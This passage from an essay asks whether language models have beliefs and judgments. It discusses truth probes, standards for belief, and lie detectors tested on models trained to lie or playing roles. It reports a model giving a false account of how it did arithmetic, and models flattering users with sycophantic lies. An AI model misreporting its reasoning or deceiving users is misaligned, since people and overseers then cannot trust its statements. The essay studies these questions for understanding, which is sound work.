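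Poulis and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of a model with 32 layers, a probe fitted to affirmative sentences sorted almost all negated ones the wrong way round. By the middle layers it sorted them correctly. The network seems to process what the sentence is about first and "not" a little later. This can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had recorded the last few layers of their model. The weakness of that model may have mattered more.

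Probes still fail on harder sentences. Poulis and colleagues tested them on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They measured how often a probe ranked a true sentence above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. On lists of five cities, a probe fitted to lists of two scored 0.57, while one fitted to lists of five scored 0.82. Probes fitted to sums with one operation also did badly on sums with two or three. The models were small (2 to 9 billion parameters), and Poulis and colleagues looked only at the last token and only for straight directions. The sign of truth might be somewhere else in such cases, or in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

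### Four conditions for a belief

Suppose that a probe does sort true sentences from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for saying that it has found something like a belief:

- **Accuracy.** What the probe reads off should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and meaning. If the model's state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup".
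- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the activations should work for different subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state, as it would on a belief, to work out what to print.

A state can meet each condition more or less fully. The states the early probes found were fairly accurate but badly incoherent. Even now we shouldn't expect perfect coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence of the formal kind it tested, but people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

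A more recent experiment seems to have found a state that does well on accuracy and uniformity but fails on use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected true and false statements of several kinds, including definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within stories. They added cases where a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. Probes fitted to one kind of statement did little better than chance at detecting these "sycophantic" lies. But a single probe fitted to all the kinds together did well on each of them, so the activations did contain a general direction for truth.

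Ying and colleagues then pushed a smaller model's activations along this general direction and asked it roughly 1,000 factual questions. If the model had been relying on that direction to answer, the push should have made the right answer more likely relative to a wrong one. Instead, it made the right answer about 7 per cent less likely on average, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of statement made it about 5 per cent more likely. So the researchers could use the general direction to identify true statements, but it did not appear to help the model answer correctly. These effects are small, however, and the questions were all factual, whereas the general direction had been fitted partly to the sycophantic lies. A different test might show that the model does use the general direction.

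Use is the condition that matters most to a functionalist, who defines a mental state by its causal role. It is also the hardest to test because, as Geach argued, how a belief affects behaviour depends on what else the believer believes and wants. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. They then alter its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as less true. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief.

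We can predict this change only because the prompt says what the person wants and we assume the model is trying to help. Altering a noun from plural to singular is much easier to interpret, because the verb should change to match. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model trying to deceive us would also do better with true beliefs, but would use them differently. So the problem of separating beliefs from wants comes back when we look inside the model, although researchers can at least change one state at a time and watch the results.

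Uniformity is less closely connected to belief. If Ruth's brain stored what she thinks about the weather quite differently from what she thinks about her brother, she would still think both things. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this condition mainly because it makes a representation useful to people trying to read it. A model that fails it might still have beliefs that are hard to find.

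### Getting the sum right and the method wrong

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They describe two processes that run in parallel. One estimates the approximate total. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

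That is the method children learn at school, and the training text must describe it many times. The model had presumably learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Nobody could have discovered this from the conversation, because a model that did carry the 1 could have given the same answer and explanation. Levinstein and Herrmann had already warned that a model asked about its own beliefs need not base its answer on its inner state, since it only has to produce a reasonable one.

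The case counts against treating a model's account of its reasoning as a report of the judgments it made along the way. It gives much less reason to deny that the model judged the total to be 95. People often know that 6 and 9 make 15 without being able to say how they worked it out, and the patient who chose the shovel explained his choice fluently but wrongly. If Ruth misdescribed how she had added up a bill, we would still think she had a view about the total.

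The researchers also found that the network uses the step for numbers ending in 6 and 9 in tasks not presented as sums, such as predicting the year of a journal article from the volume number. The step therefore looks more like part of a general method of adding than a memorised answer. Evidence of this kind wouldn't satisfy Ross, since some function like quus will fit these processes as well, but it would lead most people to say that the network adds.

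### Ready to report, or judging?

Some inner states may be more closely connected with what a model can say. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published research on "verbalizable" representations, those that a model can put into words. Suppose a model reading about black cloud in the west has such a representation with the content *it will rain*. Is it judging that it will rain?

Being ready to report something isn't enough for judgment. Ruth could tell you her address at any time, but she isn't continually judging that she lives there. Her readiness is a disposition and resembles a lasting belief. She can also put a thought into words without accepting it, as when she says she is wondering whether it will rain. To be like her judgment, the model's state would have to begin at some point in the text, represent its content as true and not merely possible, and affect what the model does next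 whether or not anyone asks about it.

Judgment doesn't seem to require readiness to report, either. In the addition case, the step that determines the answer's last digit never appears in the model's explanation. If some of a model's inner steps are judgments, this might be one that the model can't describe.

An experiment by Poulis and colleagues bears on the difference between having a content in mind and judging it to be true. In one version, the prompt contained only a sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In another, the prompt first asked whether the sentence was correct. For simple facts, the direction in the model's activations that separated true sentences from false ones in the first version was almost unrelated to the direction in the second. We might expect something like this if the question led the model to settle whether the sentence was true. But a question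 also changes what the model has to print next, so the activations could easily differ for some other reason, and the result is at most a hint about where to look for a judgment.

### From carrying information to believing

Goldstein and Levinstein compare what researchers have found inside language models with the main philosophical theories of representation. Some theories require that a state carry information about something, and probes show that activations do. Others require that the state cause behaviour, which researchers can test by editing the state. Others require that the system reason with its states in familiar ways, that the structure of those states match what they represent, or that the states result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. They treat this as half of what belief requires. The other half is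 having dispositions to act, and they were unsure whether language models have these.

Their case for representation is strong because it doesn't depend on any one theory. But representing something is not the same as believing it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give the example of tracks in the snow, from which we can learn which animals have passed, though the snow doesn't know anything about animals. Even in a mind, not every representation is a belief. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake simply because it is false, even if the belief made them more confident in the kitchen.

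Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a state is a belief only if truth is the standard by which it counts as correct. They doubt that any state of a model trained only to continue text meets this requirement. Such a model might contain an elaborate picture of the world, but the picture's function is to help predict text, so a simpler, false picture that predicted the text better would not be defective. When developers train a model further by rewarding truthful answers, its states acquire the function of producing such answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think these states can then become beliefs.

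The distinction between representing and believing seems right, but the argument about training is less convincing. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, yet we came to track the truth because it helped. If the aim of a process set the standard for everything it produced, our own beliefs would be judged by whether they helped us reproduce. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that people also correct one another and care about being right, which gives their beliefs a further standard. Reward from human raters is a doubtful substitute for this, though, because raters can reward only what they take to be true. Ying and colleagues found that further training moved a model's representations of sycophantic lies further from those of other falsehoods. Probes fitted to other kinds of statement became worse at detecting those lies, with their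 score for the largest model falling from 0.74 to 0.62.

The standard that Hofweber and colleagues have in mind also comes partly from how developers trained the model. If this is right, two networks could have the same activations now even though only one of them has beliefs. Neither looking inside the networks nor watching their behaviour would be enough to tell them apart.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious task he calls "thought logging", which is to build a system that records a model's attitudes over time, such as what it believes, what it wants and how probable it thinks something is. For a model reading Ruth's weather report, an entry might show when the model concluded that it would rain. Such a log is close to what we would need to settle whether a model makes judgments.

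Existing methods supply only parts of such a record. We can't tell from activity that goes with the word "rain" whether the model takes it to be raining, is considering whether it is, or is writing a story about a storm. A probe for truth comes closer, but it classifies only the sentences that a researcher has thought to test. It's also unclear which attitude the probe detects. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, probes fitted to other kinds of truth also worked on statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". The model presumably doesn't believe that Frodo existed, so the probes may detect something closer to *this is the correct thing to say here* than to belief.

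### Are probes independent of behaviour?

A critic could say that probes still rely on the evidence they were supposed to replace. Researchers fit a probe to labels they supplied, and they check an intervention by looking at what the model outputs.

For simple facts, the labels come from an atlas or an encyclopedia, not from the model's behaviour. The labels alone don't produce the result either. When Bao and colleagues fitted the same probes to a network whose numbers they had set at random, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained network, so the probes must be detecting something that training put there. A probe can also disagree with what the model prints. Levinstein and Herrmann report that the method without labels was slightly more accurate than the models' answers in its inventors' own tests.

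Interventions rely on outputs, but they go beyond strictly behavioural evidence. A system's full behavioural profile doesn't include what it would do if someone changed its activations. A lookup table and a network could share a profile but respond differently to such internal changes. It is also reasonable to start from behaviour, as physicists did when they identified magnetised iron by what it attracted before they discovered how it differed inside.

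However, training a probe on the labels assumes that the model believes what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe with someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite of what he says. The forecasts are accurate and rely entirely on the uncle's answers, but they don't report what he thinks. A probe trained to match the truth could misreport a model's mistaken beliefs in the same way. Researchers also can't easily tell whether a probe has found truth or a property that nearly always accompanies it, because every sentence they can confidently label as true is also one that most experts accept and that anyone can look up.

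The difficulty is worst when a model may be saying something it doesn't believe, which is also when evidence from inside the model would be most useful. As Smith and colleagues argue, researchers can't avoid this by training a model to lie and testing a lie detector on it, because they still have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says and isn't just producing a learned response.

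Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to show that 13 models trained to lie had hidden beliefs. He looked for these beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and checked that they carried over to new tasks. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, detectors that used activations worked better on more capable models. These detectors did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. The only detector that still worked well read the written reasoning. It was 82 per cent accurate, but Cooney points out that this was partly because he had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

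Role-play raises a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject well-known facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested could not reliably identify the false answers, especially when distinguishing them from true answers given by the same character. If the beliefs are the network's, the probes are missing falsehoods that the network can recognise, but if they are the character's, the false answers may be sincere and so not lies. We can't use the activations to choose between these interpretations until we have decided whose beliefs the probe is supposed to measure.
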